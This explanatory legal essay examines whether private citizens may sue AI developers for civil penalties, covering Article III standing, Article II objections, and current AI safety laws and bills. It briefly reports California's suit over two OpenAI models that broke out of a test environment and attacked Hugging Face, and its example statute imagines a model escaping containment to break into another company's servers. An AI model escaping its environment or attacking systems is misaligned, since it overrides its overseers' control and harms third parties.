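# Private enforcement of civil penalties against AI developers: standing and the separation of powers

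## Civil penalties, private enforcers and the constitutional limits on them

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a lawbreaker to pay, usually to the government, to punish and deter. The amount does not depend on what any plaintiff lost. Normally an agency or an attorney general sues for the penalty, but American legislatures have also let private people bring such suits, most often in environmental law. Policy groups now argue over whether to allow them against companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Private suits for civil penalties face two constitutional objections. The first is that the plaintiff gains nothing personal from a penalty that goes to the government, and the second is that punishing breaches of public law is the executive's job.

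Suppose Congress requires every frontier developer (a company that trains AI models above a threshold of computing power, commonly 10^26 operations) to publish a safety report before it releases a new model. The penalty for a missing report is up to $1 million, payable to the US Treasury. One developer releases a model without publishing a report, and the responsible agency does not sue, perhaps because it is short of staff, thinks the breach minor, or has been told to leave the company alone. But the law contains a private right of action, which allows a private person to sue over a violation, and a citizen who read about the missing report in a newspaper sues for the penalty. She can point to no loss of her own, and she will collect nothing if she wins. Can a federal court hear her case?

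A similar dispute has already arisen in California, though without a lawsuit. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group could not sue for the penalty itself, because section 22757.15 of the California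 Business and Professions Code (2026) allows only the attorney general to do so.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI in state court after two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The complaint rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But the case for private enforcers concerns other breaches, those that officials ignore or punish too lightly to matter. *Privacy Qui Tam*, a law review article on data protection, argues that regulators' fines are so small beside companies' earning power that privacy law has become one more cost of doing business. Goldberg and Hansen, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, take the opposite view on AI. They point to consumer statutes on telephone calls and biometric data under which, in their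 account, lawyers turned technical breaches into large payouts. They want state attorneys general to lead enforcement. They also want the law to separate suits that compensate injured people from suits that police compliance, which is much the same distinction that the constitutional cases depend on.

### Who gets the money, and for what

Four remedies come up again and again in these cases.

| Remedy | Who receives it | What sets the amount | Purpose |
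|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The injured plaintiff | The loss that the plaintiff proves | To make good a past harm |
| Statutory damages | The person wronged | A sum or range in the statute, without proof of the amount lost | To compensate where loss is hard to measure, and to make suing worthwhile |
| Civil penalty | Usually the government | The gravity of the breach and the defendant's circumstances | To punish and deter |
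| Injunction | Nobody; the court orders the defendant to do something or to stop | No money changes hands | To end or prevent a harm |

The distinction between statutory damages and penalties is less clear than it appears in the table. The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that flagged consumers whose first and last names matched a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A company that wilfully violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act owes the consumer either actual losses or a statutory sum between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and attorney's fees. The jury awarded each of 8,185 people $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. A verdict of that size punishes as a fine does, but it counts as damages because the law gives the money to the people wronged.

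Civil penalties are not based on the plaintiff's loss. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a case about penalties for securities fraud, the Supreme Court (2024) distinguished money meant to punish or deter from money that solely restores the status quo. The Clean Water Act, for example, does not list the neighbours' losses among the factors a judge considers when setting a penalty. The listed factors are the seriousness of the violations, the polluter's profit from them, its record, its good faith, the penalty's effect on its finances and any other matters that justice may require.

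### Four kinds of private enforcer

The oldest kind of private enforcer is the injured person who sues for damages. Sergio Ramirez, the named plaintiff in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, tried to buy a car in 2011, but the salesman told him his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car instead. His suit helped enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but only as a by-product of his claim for what had happened to him.

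In a citizen suit, a private person sues in their own name to enforce a public law, and any civil penalty goes to the government. Congress authorized these suits in environmental statutes, usually giving officials the chance to act first. Under the Clean Water Act, the plaintiff must give notice and wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing its own lawsuit.

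In a qui tam action, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name for a share of the recovery. The main American example is the False Claims Act, a federal statute against defrauding the government. A relator in the AI case would sue on behalf of the United States and keep part of the $1 million.

The last kind of private enforcer is a plaintiff whom a state legislature allows to represent the public, or the state itself, in state court. California lets employees do this over breaches of its labor code. Such a plaintiff can resemble a citizen-suit plaintiff or a relator, depending on how the state divides the money. But because the authority comes from a state legislature, the federal constitution's rules about Congress and the president do not govern the grant.

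### Standing: what the plaintiff gains

Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to require that the plaintiff have a personal stake in the outcome, which it calls standing. Under the modern test, which the Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a concrete harm that affects the plaintiff personally and is actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's unlawful conduct, and a favourable judgment must be likely to redress it.

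Plaintiffs can lose on any part of the standing test. In *Lujan*, wildlife groups challenged a rule that relieved federal agencies of a duty to consult about endangered species when funding projects abroad. One member had visited Egypt in 1986 and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile. Another had been to Sri Lanka and wanted to go back to see elephants and leopards, but when a lawyer asked for a date she had none: "Not next year, I will say." The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. Four justices also found that the groups had not shown that a ruling would redress the injury, since the agencies funding the projects were not parties to the suit and one of them supplied less than a tenth of the money for the Sri Lankan dam project. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, admitted that it may seem trivial to ask for plane tickets. The Federal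 Judicial Center's history of the doctrine describes a case in which the injury was beyond doubt. Poor patients whom a hospital had turned away sued over a change in tax policy, and they lost because nobody could say that reversing the policy would have got them treated.

In *Lujan*, six justices also rejected the argument that the citizen in the AI case would most like to make. The Endangered Species Act says that "any person" may sue, and the groups argued that Congress could create a right to have the law obeyed and treat its breach as the injury. The Supreme Court held that a bare interest in seeing the law followed, which everyone shares, was not enough. It did leave room for Congress to recognise harms that exist in fact but that the law had previously ignored, and it set apart the unusual case in which a statute offers a cash bounty to the winner.

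That was a suit against the government. *TransUnion*, decided five to four, applied the same rule to suits against private companies. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, gave the example of a factory that pollutes land in Maine. The landowner may sue, but a plaintiff in Hawaii may not, even if Congress gives her a right of action with statutory damages, because the pollution has not harmed her. Justice Thomas's dissent would have let Congress create duties owed to individuals and allow those individuals to sue over a breach without further proof of harm. The majority answered that Congress could then give every American a right to clean air and $100 from any polluter anywhere. In the opening case, the developer's lawyers would argue that the citizen is in the same position as the plaintiff in Hawaii.

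A plaintiff must also have standing for each remedy she seeks, a rule the Supreme Court applied strictly to the credit files. Of the 8,185 people in the class, 1,853 had suffered a harm like defamation, because the bureau had sent their flagged reports to businesses. The other 6,332 files had stayed inside the company, and the Court compared them to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The risk that a file might be sent out could have supported an injunction if it was serious and close enough, but it could not by itself support damages. So a plaintiff who persuades a court to order the missing safety report published must still show how the $1 million penalty would redress her injury. The Supreme Court (2000) accepted this rule in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, a river-pollution case, but held that the deterrent effect of a penalty can sometimes satisfy it.

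### Article II: whose power the plaintiff uses

Article II's Vesting Clause places the executive power in the president, and its Take Care Clause obliges the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Under its Appointments Clause, the president nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, though Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers. Someone who sues for a public penalty chooses which lawbreaker to pursue, how much to ask for and when to settle. Prosecutors make those choices for the government, and they answer to the president. No one appointed the citizen in the AI case, she answers to no one, and the president cannot fire her. A person suing over her own losses makes the same choices, but about a claim that belongs to her.

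The law here is less settled than the confident language of the opinions suggests. In *Lujan* the Court warned that letting anyone sue over agencies' compliance would transfer the president's most important duty to the courts, but the defendant there was a cabinet secretary. In *TransUnion* the defendant was a company, and the majority wrote that deciding how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers belongs to the executive, because private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people". That remark concerned plaintiffs who had suffered no harm, so it leaves open whether a plaintiff who has been harmed may seek a public penalty. Justice Kennedy raised that question in *Laidlaw*, where he joined the majority on standing but wrote separately that private plaintiffs' pursuit of public fines raised "difficult and fundamental questions" under Article II, which he would leave for a later case.

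Some scholars doubt that constitutional structure explains the trend. Beske (2023), in *The Court and the Private Plaintiff*, argues that the justices prefer public to private enforcement, and less enforcement overall, and have used standing doctrine to achieve a litigation reform that its supporters could not get through Congress. She may be right about the motive, but lower courts have to apply the doctrine either way.

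### Why an answer to one objection can feed the other

Standing concerns what the plaintiff gains, and Article II concerns whose power she uses. A legislature cannot deal with the two separately, because the obvious fixes for one conflict with those for the other.

Suppose Congress offers the citizen a tenth of the penalty. She now gains something, and the bounty that *Lujan* set apart comes to her aid. But she earns it by pressing the government's claim, not her own, so she looks more than before like a paid prosecutor whom nobody appointed. (The money alone would not do. The plaintiff in Hawaii would pocket statutory damages too, and the Court still shut her out. The relator's position is better because the claim she shares in is the government's, and the government has been wronged.)

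Congress could instead allow suits only by people whom the missing report has actually hurt, suing in their own names. Their personal dispute with the developer weakens the Article II objection, but a penalty paid to the Treasury does not repair their injury. They can answer that the penalty redresses their injury by deterring the developer from future violations, but that deterrence benefits the whole country and not just them. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Laidlaw*, complained that a small private injury had become "a lever that will move the world". A stronger deterrence argument therefore makes the suit look more like a public prosecution.

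Congress could also let the attorney general take over or dismiss any private suit. That would largely meet the Article II objection, but it would also return control of the case to the officials whose inaction caused the problem. The Justice Department maintains that it already has such a power under at least one environmental statute. In June 2026 it told a federal court in Mississippi that it may end a Clean Air Act citizen suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power a data centre. According to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, xAI went further and argued that the citizen-suit clause itself violates Article II.

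Both objections rest on the federal Constitution. Article III limits federal courts, whether the plaintiff sues under state or federal law, and Article II limits what Congress may do with federal executive power. State constitutions have their own rules on who may sue and who enforces the law, and some are much looser. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* predicted after *TransUnion* that some plaintiffs would turn to state courts that do not require Article III standing. California's AI law, SB 53, is a state law, so if the legislature ever let private plaintiffs seek its penalties, they could file in a California court.

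## Who may enforce today's AI safety and transparency laws

The citizen in the opening case could sue because the law she sued under contained a private right of action. The main American laws on frontier AI let only public officials seek civil penalties, and the best-developed bill in Congress would do the same. Some newer laws on chatbots let private people sue, but only for harm to themselves, and they recover damages rather than civil penalties.

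### State laws

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They can incur the penalty by failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about the risks of their models, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow their own framework. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty. The act does not count each day as a new violation, so a developer whose report is a month late faces the same maximum as one whose report is a day late, unless the attorney general persuades a court to count violations differently.

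SB 53 does let one group of private people sue. Employees who work on safety risks can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and a court may order the developer to pay their legal fees if they win. These suits are over the retaliation, so winning one would not make the developer publish a missing report or pay a penalty for it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version stated that it created no private right of action. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and still relies on the attorney general to sue. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the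 act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have taken over all three state laws. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), state attorneys general would have kept their authority to enforce the standards. The drafters assumed that public officials would do the enforcing. California's plans also rely on public enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down, put the major companies under continuing review by independent evaluators, and cap the computing power a company may use to have AI do AI research. None of this is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to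 stop rogue AI*, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are programs that people use for conversation and company. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Under this law, however, a person who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation may sue for an injunction, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation (whichever is greater), and for legal fees. The phrase comes from the federal law of standing, so the state statute includes a requirement that a federal court would impose anyway. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot could try to meet it, but someone who had only read about the chatbot in a newspaper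 could not.

A pending New Jersey bill, A5607, would combine civil penalties with private suits for damages. The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) describes a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and a separate right for users harmed by breaches of the bill's privacy and operating rules to sue for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Supporters say they based the bill on a model drafted by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, yet it would give injured users no claim to the civil penalty. Neither house has passed the bill.

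### Federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House in July, is the most detailed federal proposal. It would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. Disobeying an emergency order to suspend a model would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could mean prison.

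The US Attorney General could sue for these penalties. So could a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the incident reports, except in cases involving an emergency order. A state attorney general would normally have to send the federal government a copy of the complaint before filing it, and the US Attorney General could intervene and appeal. While a federal case was pending, a state could not sue over the same violations, and a state case already under way would have to wait.

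The FRONTIER Act would give the public no right to sue AI companies for violating it. Any member of the public could send the Commerce Department a confidential report of an incident, but officials could choose whether to review it, whereas they must review reports from developers. A person who was seriously injured, or the representative of someone who died, could sue the licensed organisation that had assessed the developer's safety practices, but only for wilful misconduct proved by clear and convincing evidence. If the government restricted a model on catastrophic-risk grounds without following the bill's procedure, the developer could sue to stop it.

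The bill does not specify who would receive the penalties. Federal officials must generally deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, so a penalty won by the US Attorney General would presumably go there. It is less clear where a penalty won by a state attorney general would go, though the drafters may have meant the state to keep it.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had still not published the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems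 help build new models with little human involvement. Until Trahan publishes the text, the July bill is the best guide to who would enforce the new version.

Even less is known about who could enforce two rival proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. In a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" but did not say who could sue for them, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the newsletter *Transformer*. Under such a licensing law, the government would act mainly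 by refusing approval, which needs no lawsuit, and penalties would matter mostly against a company that released a model without permission.

Some members of Congress do want private suits, but for damages. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Trahan floated a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft's intended plaintiffs as people whom AI systems have harmed. Together, Trahan's two proposals would have officials police compliance and victims seek compensation, much as Goldberg and Hansen recommended. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, a bill against discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending, would let individuals sue over what an algorithm had done to them, and would also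 let the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce its rules.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who may sue | Maximum | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | The state |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state |
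| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | In force | A person injured by the violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus fees | The plaintiff |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, under revision | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who have opted in | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breach of an emergency order | Not specified |

The arguments over private suits under AI laws are largely the same as those over data privacy, on which Congress has already split. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that Democrats have backed a private right of action, while a House Republican draft would leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

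### The case for private enforcers

*Privacy Qui Tam* called regulators' fines a cost of doing business, and that point applies with more force to AI. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A single $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of that. Because each day of a breach counts separately, a breach that lasted a whole year could cost $365 million, but only if somebody sues. The July text appropriates no money for enforcement. It lets the Commerce Department charge fees to cover its registry of large developers, and it lets officials read audit reports, but it gives them no power to subpoena anything else. Private plaintiffs would bring their own lawyers. If their case survived a motion to dismiss, they could also use discovery to make the developer hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

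Even officials with enough money to sue may not want to. Tam observes that the current administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards led by industry. The Commerce Department, which would receive the incident reports under the FRONTIER Act, is already suspected of going easy on a large technology company. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. Even if he is right, a citizen-suit clause would be a useful safeguard for cases in which an agency fails to follow proper procedure.

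The states' record is more encouraging. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, though not under SB 53, and in November Democrats won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Some of the new attorneys general may be eager to take on AI companies. But their election also helps advocates of private suits, who can fairly ask why enforcing a safety law should depend on who won the last election.

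The last argument is that outsiders cannot detect many violations. An outsider can see that a developer has released a model without a transparency report, but not that it has failed to report an incident, because incident reports are confidential under the FRONTIER Act and the developer has every reason not to disclose the failure. Nor can she easily tell whether the company is following its own framework. The Midas Project had only OpenAI's public documents to go on when it accused the company, and the dispute soon became one about wording. Employees know much more, which makes the qui tam action attractive. Such actions often rely on insiders in fraud cases, and *Privacy Qui Tam* proposes extending them to data protection. But employees also have the most to lose, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not protect them from retaliation. Citizen suits would therefore work much better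 against failures to publish than against secret breaches, which are probably more dangerous.

### The case against

Illinois illustrates Goldberg and Hansen's warning about lawyers who turn technical breaches into large payouts. The state's biometric privacy act lets people recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), it held that a company broke the law each time it scanned an employee's finger without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the counting rule the following year.

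Those suits sought statutory damages, so the plaintiffs and their lawyers shared the money. A civil penalty payable to the Treasury removes that incentive, and a judge who may award "up to" $1 million can award much less. But counting violations by the day multiplies liability, as it did for White Castle, and gives a plaintiff leverage to obtain a settlement in a trivial case. If the statute also makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers, some lawyers will look for breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missing date or a broken link, and avoid harder cases about safety. An attorney general with a limited budget has to choose cases more carefully.

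The technology industry's main complaint is inconsistency. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor in May to veto a broad AI law, SB 5, because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". The governor signed it anyway. The CCIA was objecting to differences between states, but private suits could also lead to conflicting readings of a single law. Two judges might read the same framework and disagree about whether the developer had followed it, as OpenAI and the Midas Project already have. Appeals courts can settle such conflicts, but only after years of litigation, while a regulator could issue guidance in months.

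If developers must follow their own safety frameworks and anyone can sue them for failing to, they have a reason to promise less. A safety team might want to commit to pausing deployment when a model crosses some threshold, and the company's lawyers would change this to a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Enforcement by officials also creates some of this pressure, but officials would probably forgive good-faith lapses more often than a private plaintiff looking for a case.

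These objections seem to me strongest against suits for statutory damages and suits over vague commitments. They are much weaker when a developer has plainly failed to publish a document and the government has done nothing for months. Goldberg and Hansen's alternative, enforcement by state attorneys general, helps only if at least one attorney general is willing to sue.

### The example statute

No legislature has yet enacted an AI law with all the disputed features, so an invented one has to serve. The example statute is a fictional act of Congress with these terms:

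1. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, and must follow it.
2. It must report a critical incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of it. Critical incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a loss of control over a model.
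3. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as another violation. The money goes to the US Treasury.
4. Any person may sue the developer in federal court for the penalty, after giving 60 days' notice to the company and the Attorney General.
5. Nobody may bring such a suit if the government is already prosecuting the same violation.

The duties and the daily penalty closely follow the FRONTIER Act, and the notice period and the bar on duplicate suits come from the Clean Water Act, so only the combination is new. The missing safety report in the opening case would be a violation if the developer's framework had promised a report before each release.

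Suppose that a developer learns on 1 March that one of its models has escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's servers. The report is due on 4 March, but the developer sends it on 14 March, ten days late, and the maximum penalty is $10 million. The Attorney General does nothing. A citizen hears about the delay in April, gives notice, and sues in June, by which time the Commerce Department has had the report for three months. She has suffered no loss, and any penalty would go to the Treasury. The company whose servers the model attacked could sue under the same clause, since it is also "any person", but it would not receive the penalty either. Although the Attorney General could have blocked either suit by suing first, no provision allows the government to dismiss a private suit once it is under way.

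## What injury a plaintiff can show when a developer breaks a disclosure or safety duty

In the example statute, Congress allows "any person" to sue, including the citizen in the opening case. But under *Lujan* and *TransUnion*, she must also show an injury beyond the breach itself. *TransUnion* and an earlier case about credit reporting largely determine what counts as such an injury.

### Why breaking a statute is not enough

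In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website that compiles information about people. Its profile of him described a married man in his fifties with children, a job, plenty of money and a graduate degree. Robins said all of this was wrong and hurt his prospects with employers while he was out of work. An appeals court let him sue because the website had violated his own rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, not just other people's. The Supreme Court sent the case back by six votes to two. The appeals court had confirmed that the injury was particular, meaning that it affected Robins personally, but had not asked whether it was concrete, meaning that it was real. The Court illustrated the difference with a wrong zip code, an error that concerns one identifiable person but is hard to imagine harming him if published.

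Under *Spokeo v. Robins*, judges look to history and the judgment of Congress to decide whether an intangible harm is concrete. The harm needs a close relationship to one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for a lawsuit. Congress's view carries weight but does not settle the matter. The opinion also recognized two kinds of injury that plaintiffs suing an AI developer might claim: a risk of real harm can sometimes be concrete, and so can the failure to obtain information that Congress decided to make public.

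The Supreme Court narrowed both openings in *TransUnion* five years later. The class's claim about the flagged reports succeeded only for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses. Its other two claims, about letters, are closer to an AI developer's duties. *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* (Beske 2026) describes how the credit bureau answered Ramirez's request for his file. One letter contained the file but left out the terrorist-list alert. A second letter, sent the next day, disclosed the alert but omitted the required summary of his legal rights. The other class members had received something like the second letter. The bureau may have broken the law thousands of times with these letters, but the Court let only Ramirez sue over them, because the other class members had not shown that the letters confused or distressed them, or that they had relied on them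 at all.

The dissenters' approach might not give the citizen standing either. Justice Thomas's dissent covered duties owed to individuals, and he had explained in *Spokeo* that duties owed to the public collectively are different. His example was the credit bureaus' duty to post a toll-free telephone number. A plaintiff suing over that duty would still have to show a harm of her own. A duty to publish a safety framework for everyone to read looks much more like the telephone number duty than like a duty to keep one person's file accurate. Justice Kagan's separate dissent would help the citizen more, since she would have deferred to Congress unless a suit had no reasonable connection to preventing or compensating harm, but only three justices took that view.

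### Missing information

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), two advocacy groups sought the records of an American Bar Association committee that advised the government on candidates for judgeships. The Supreme Court held that being denied the records was enough of an injury to sue, but the groups lost because the open-government law they relied on did not cover the committee. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted to see the donors and spending of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation. The Federal Election Commission had refused to classify AIPAC as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose them. Six justices found that the voters had standing, reasoning that a harm shared by millions of voters could still be concrete and that Congress had given voters a right to this information to use when voting.

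Justice Scalia objected in dissent that Congress could now let anybody supervise the enforcement of any law with "a requirement for the filing and public availability of a piece of paper". That description fits AI transparency laws fairly well.

After *Akins*, a plaintiff could argue that the statute gives the public a right to a safety document, that the developer has withheld it, that she wants it for a purpose the statute was meant to serve, and that being without it has harmed her. *TransUnion* made that harm harder to show. The class there had also claimed an informational injury, and Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) lists three reasons why the Court rejected it. The class had received the information, only in the wrong format. The Fair Credit Reporting Act was not a "sunshine" law entitling the whole public to information, as the laws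 in the two earlier cases were. And the class had identified no "downstream consequences", such as being less able to correct a mistake.

A developer that publishes nothing could not use the first two reasons, because its document is missing altogether and a law requiring publication to the world is clearly a sunshine law. It would have to rely on the third, the "downstream consequences" requirement. The law firm Goodwin (2021) warned that the Court may not have applied this requirement consistently even within *TransUnion*. Appeals courts have since disagreed about it in cases brought by "testers", disabled people who check whether hotel websites carry the accessibility details that the law requires, often with no plan to stay. According to Beske, the Second and Tenth Circuits require a downstream consequence, whereas the Fourth Circuit let a tester sue without one. The Supreme Court agreed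 to resolve the question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, then dismissed the case in 2023 on other grounds.

Where a court requires the plaintiff to show that nondisclosure had a consequence, wanting the information is not enough. *Floyd v. Insight Global* (2024) concerned a Washington State law that requires job postings to include the pay. The plaintiff applied for a job through a portal that gave no salary range, and a federal judge agreed that the posting broke the law. But the judge wrote that failing to disclose "is not an injury in and of itself". The legislature had wanted to spare people the effort of applying for jobs that turn out to pay too little, and the plaintiff had not shown that he had wasted effort in this way. A plaintiff in an AI case would likewise have to identify the benefit the missing document was meant to provide and show that she had lost it.

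Whether she has an informational injury also depends on which document is missing. Under the example statute, the developer must publish its safety framework, so a missing framework fits *Akins* well. A missing safety report is harder, because the developer owes the public one only if the framework promised it. A court could reasonably hold that Congress gave the public a right to the framework but not to every document the framework promises. A late incident report causes no informational injury, because it goes to the Commerce Department and the public has no right to read it. The FRONTIER Act's transparency reports would avoid the problem with safety reports, but its incident reports are also confidential.

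### Harm that has not happened yet

Most of what people fear from advanced AI lies in the future, so many plaintiffs would have to rely on risk. The leading case against them is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to people the government might target challenged a law that let it intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing because their injury depended on a series of uncertain events. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use this law and not another power, persuade the special surveillance court to approve, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some plaintiffs had already spent money flying abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that this did not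 give them standing, because otherwise people could create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not "certainly impending".

The Court was more forgiving in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to accuse politicians of supporting taxpayer-funded abortion, but Ohio made it a crime to tell certain lies about candidates. The state's elections commission had found probable cause against the group over the same accusation in 2010. The Court said that a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough and unanimously let the group sue before anyone had prosecuted it. The group intended to repeat the accusation, and the commission handled dozens of such complaints a year. The risk was also much easier to prove because the commission had already acted against the group once.

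*TransUnion* held that a risk that never came true cannot by itself support damages, so plaintiffs whose credit files were never sent to third parties lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely, and has no reason to sue. The example statute provides for a civil penalty rather than damages. Because *Laidlaw* treated the deterrent effect of penalties as a benefit to the plaintiff, someone suing under this statute has a good argument that the more generous standing rule for injunctions applies.

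Even under the generous rule, a plaintiff would struggle to base standing on a small chance of an enormous disaster. Suppose that a developer skips a containment test, and that this raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of all Americans by one in 10,000. With a population of 340 million, the expected toll is 3,400 deaths a year, which a regulator would consider a grave hazard. But the added chance that any particular plaintiff will die in a given year is one in 100,000, less than a tenth of the average American's chance of dying on the road. Standing depends on the individual risk. The Supreme Court said in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an injury must be "likely to occur soon", and a judge is unlikely to say that of a one-in-100,000 chance. Nobody can calculate the real figure for AI, which further weakens the plaintiff's case because she has the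 burden of proof.

Large organisations have sometimes avoided this problem by adding up their members' risks. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court allowed an environmental group to challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Each member's added lifetime risk of skin cancer was around one in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them were likely to get the disease. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), however, the Supreme Court refused to assume that a large enough group must include someone whom a logging policy would hurt.

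Adding up the members' individual risks would not work for an AI catastrophe in any case. Skin cancers develop separately in each person, so in a group of half a million, someone will very likely fall ill. A catastrophe would kill many members at once or none of them. If the violation adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it will hurt no one in the group, however large the group is.

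A plaintiff can have standing over a harm that many people share. The Supreme Court noted in *Spokeo* that each victim of a mass accident suffers a particular harm, and in *Akins* it let voters sue over a loss they shared with the whole electorate. A person whom an AI system had injured along with a million others could therefore sue. Standing is harder to show when a harm is both shared by everyone and remote, because then nothing distinguishes the plaintiff from the person in Hawaii complaining about pollution in Maine. The Court came closest to accepting a global danger as an injury in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a five-to-four decision on greenhouse gases. But the plaintiff who won was a state, to which the majority gave "special solicitude", and it was already losing coastal land to the rising sea.

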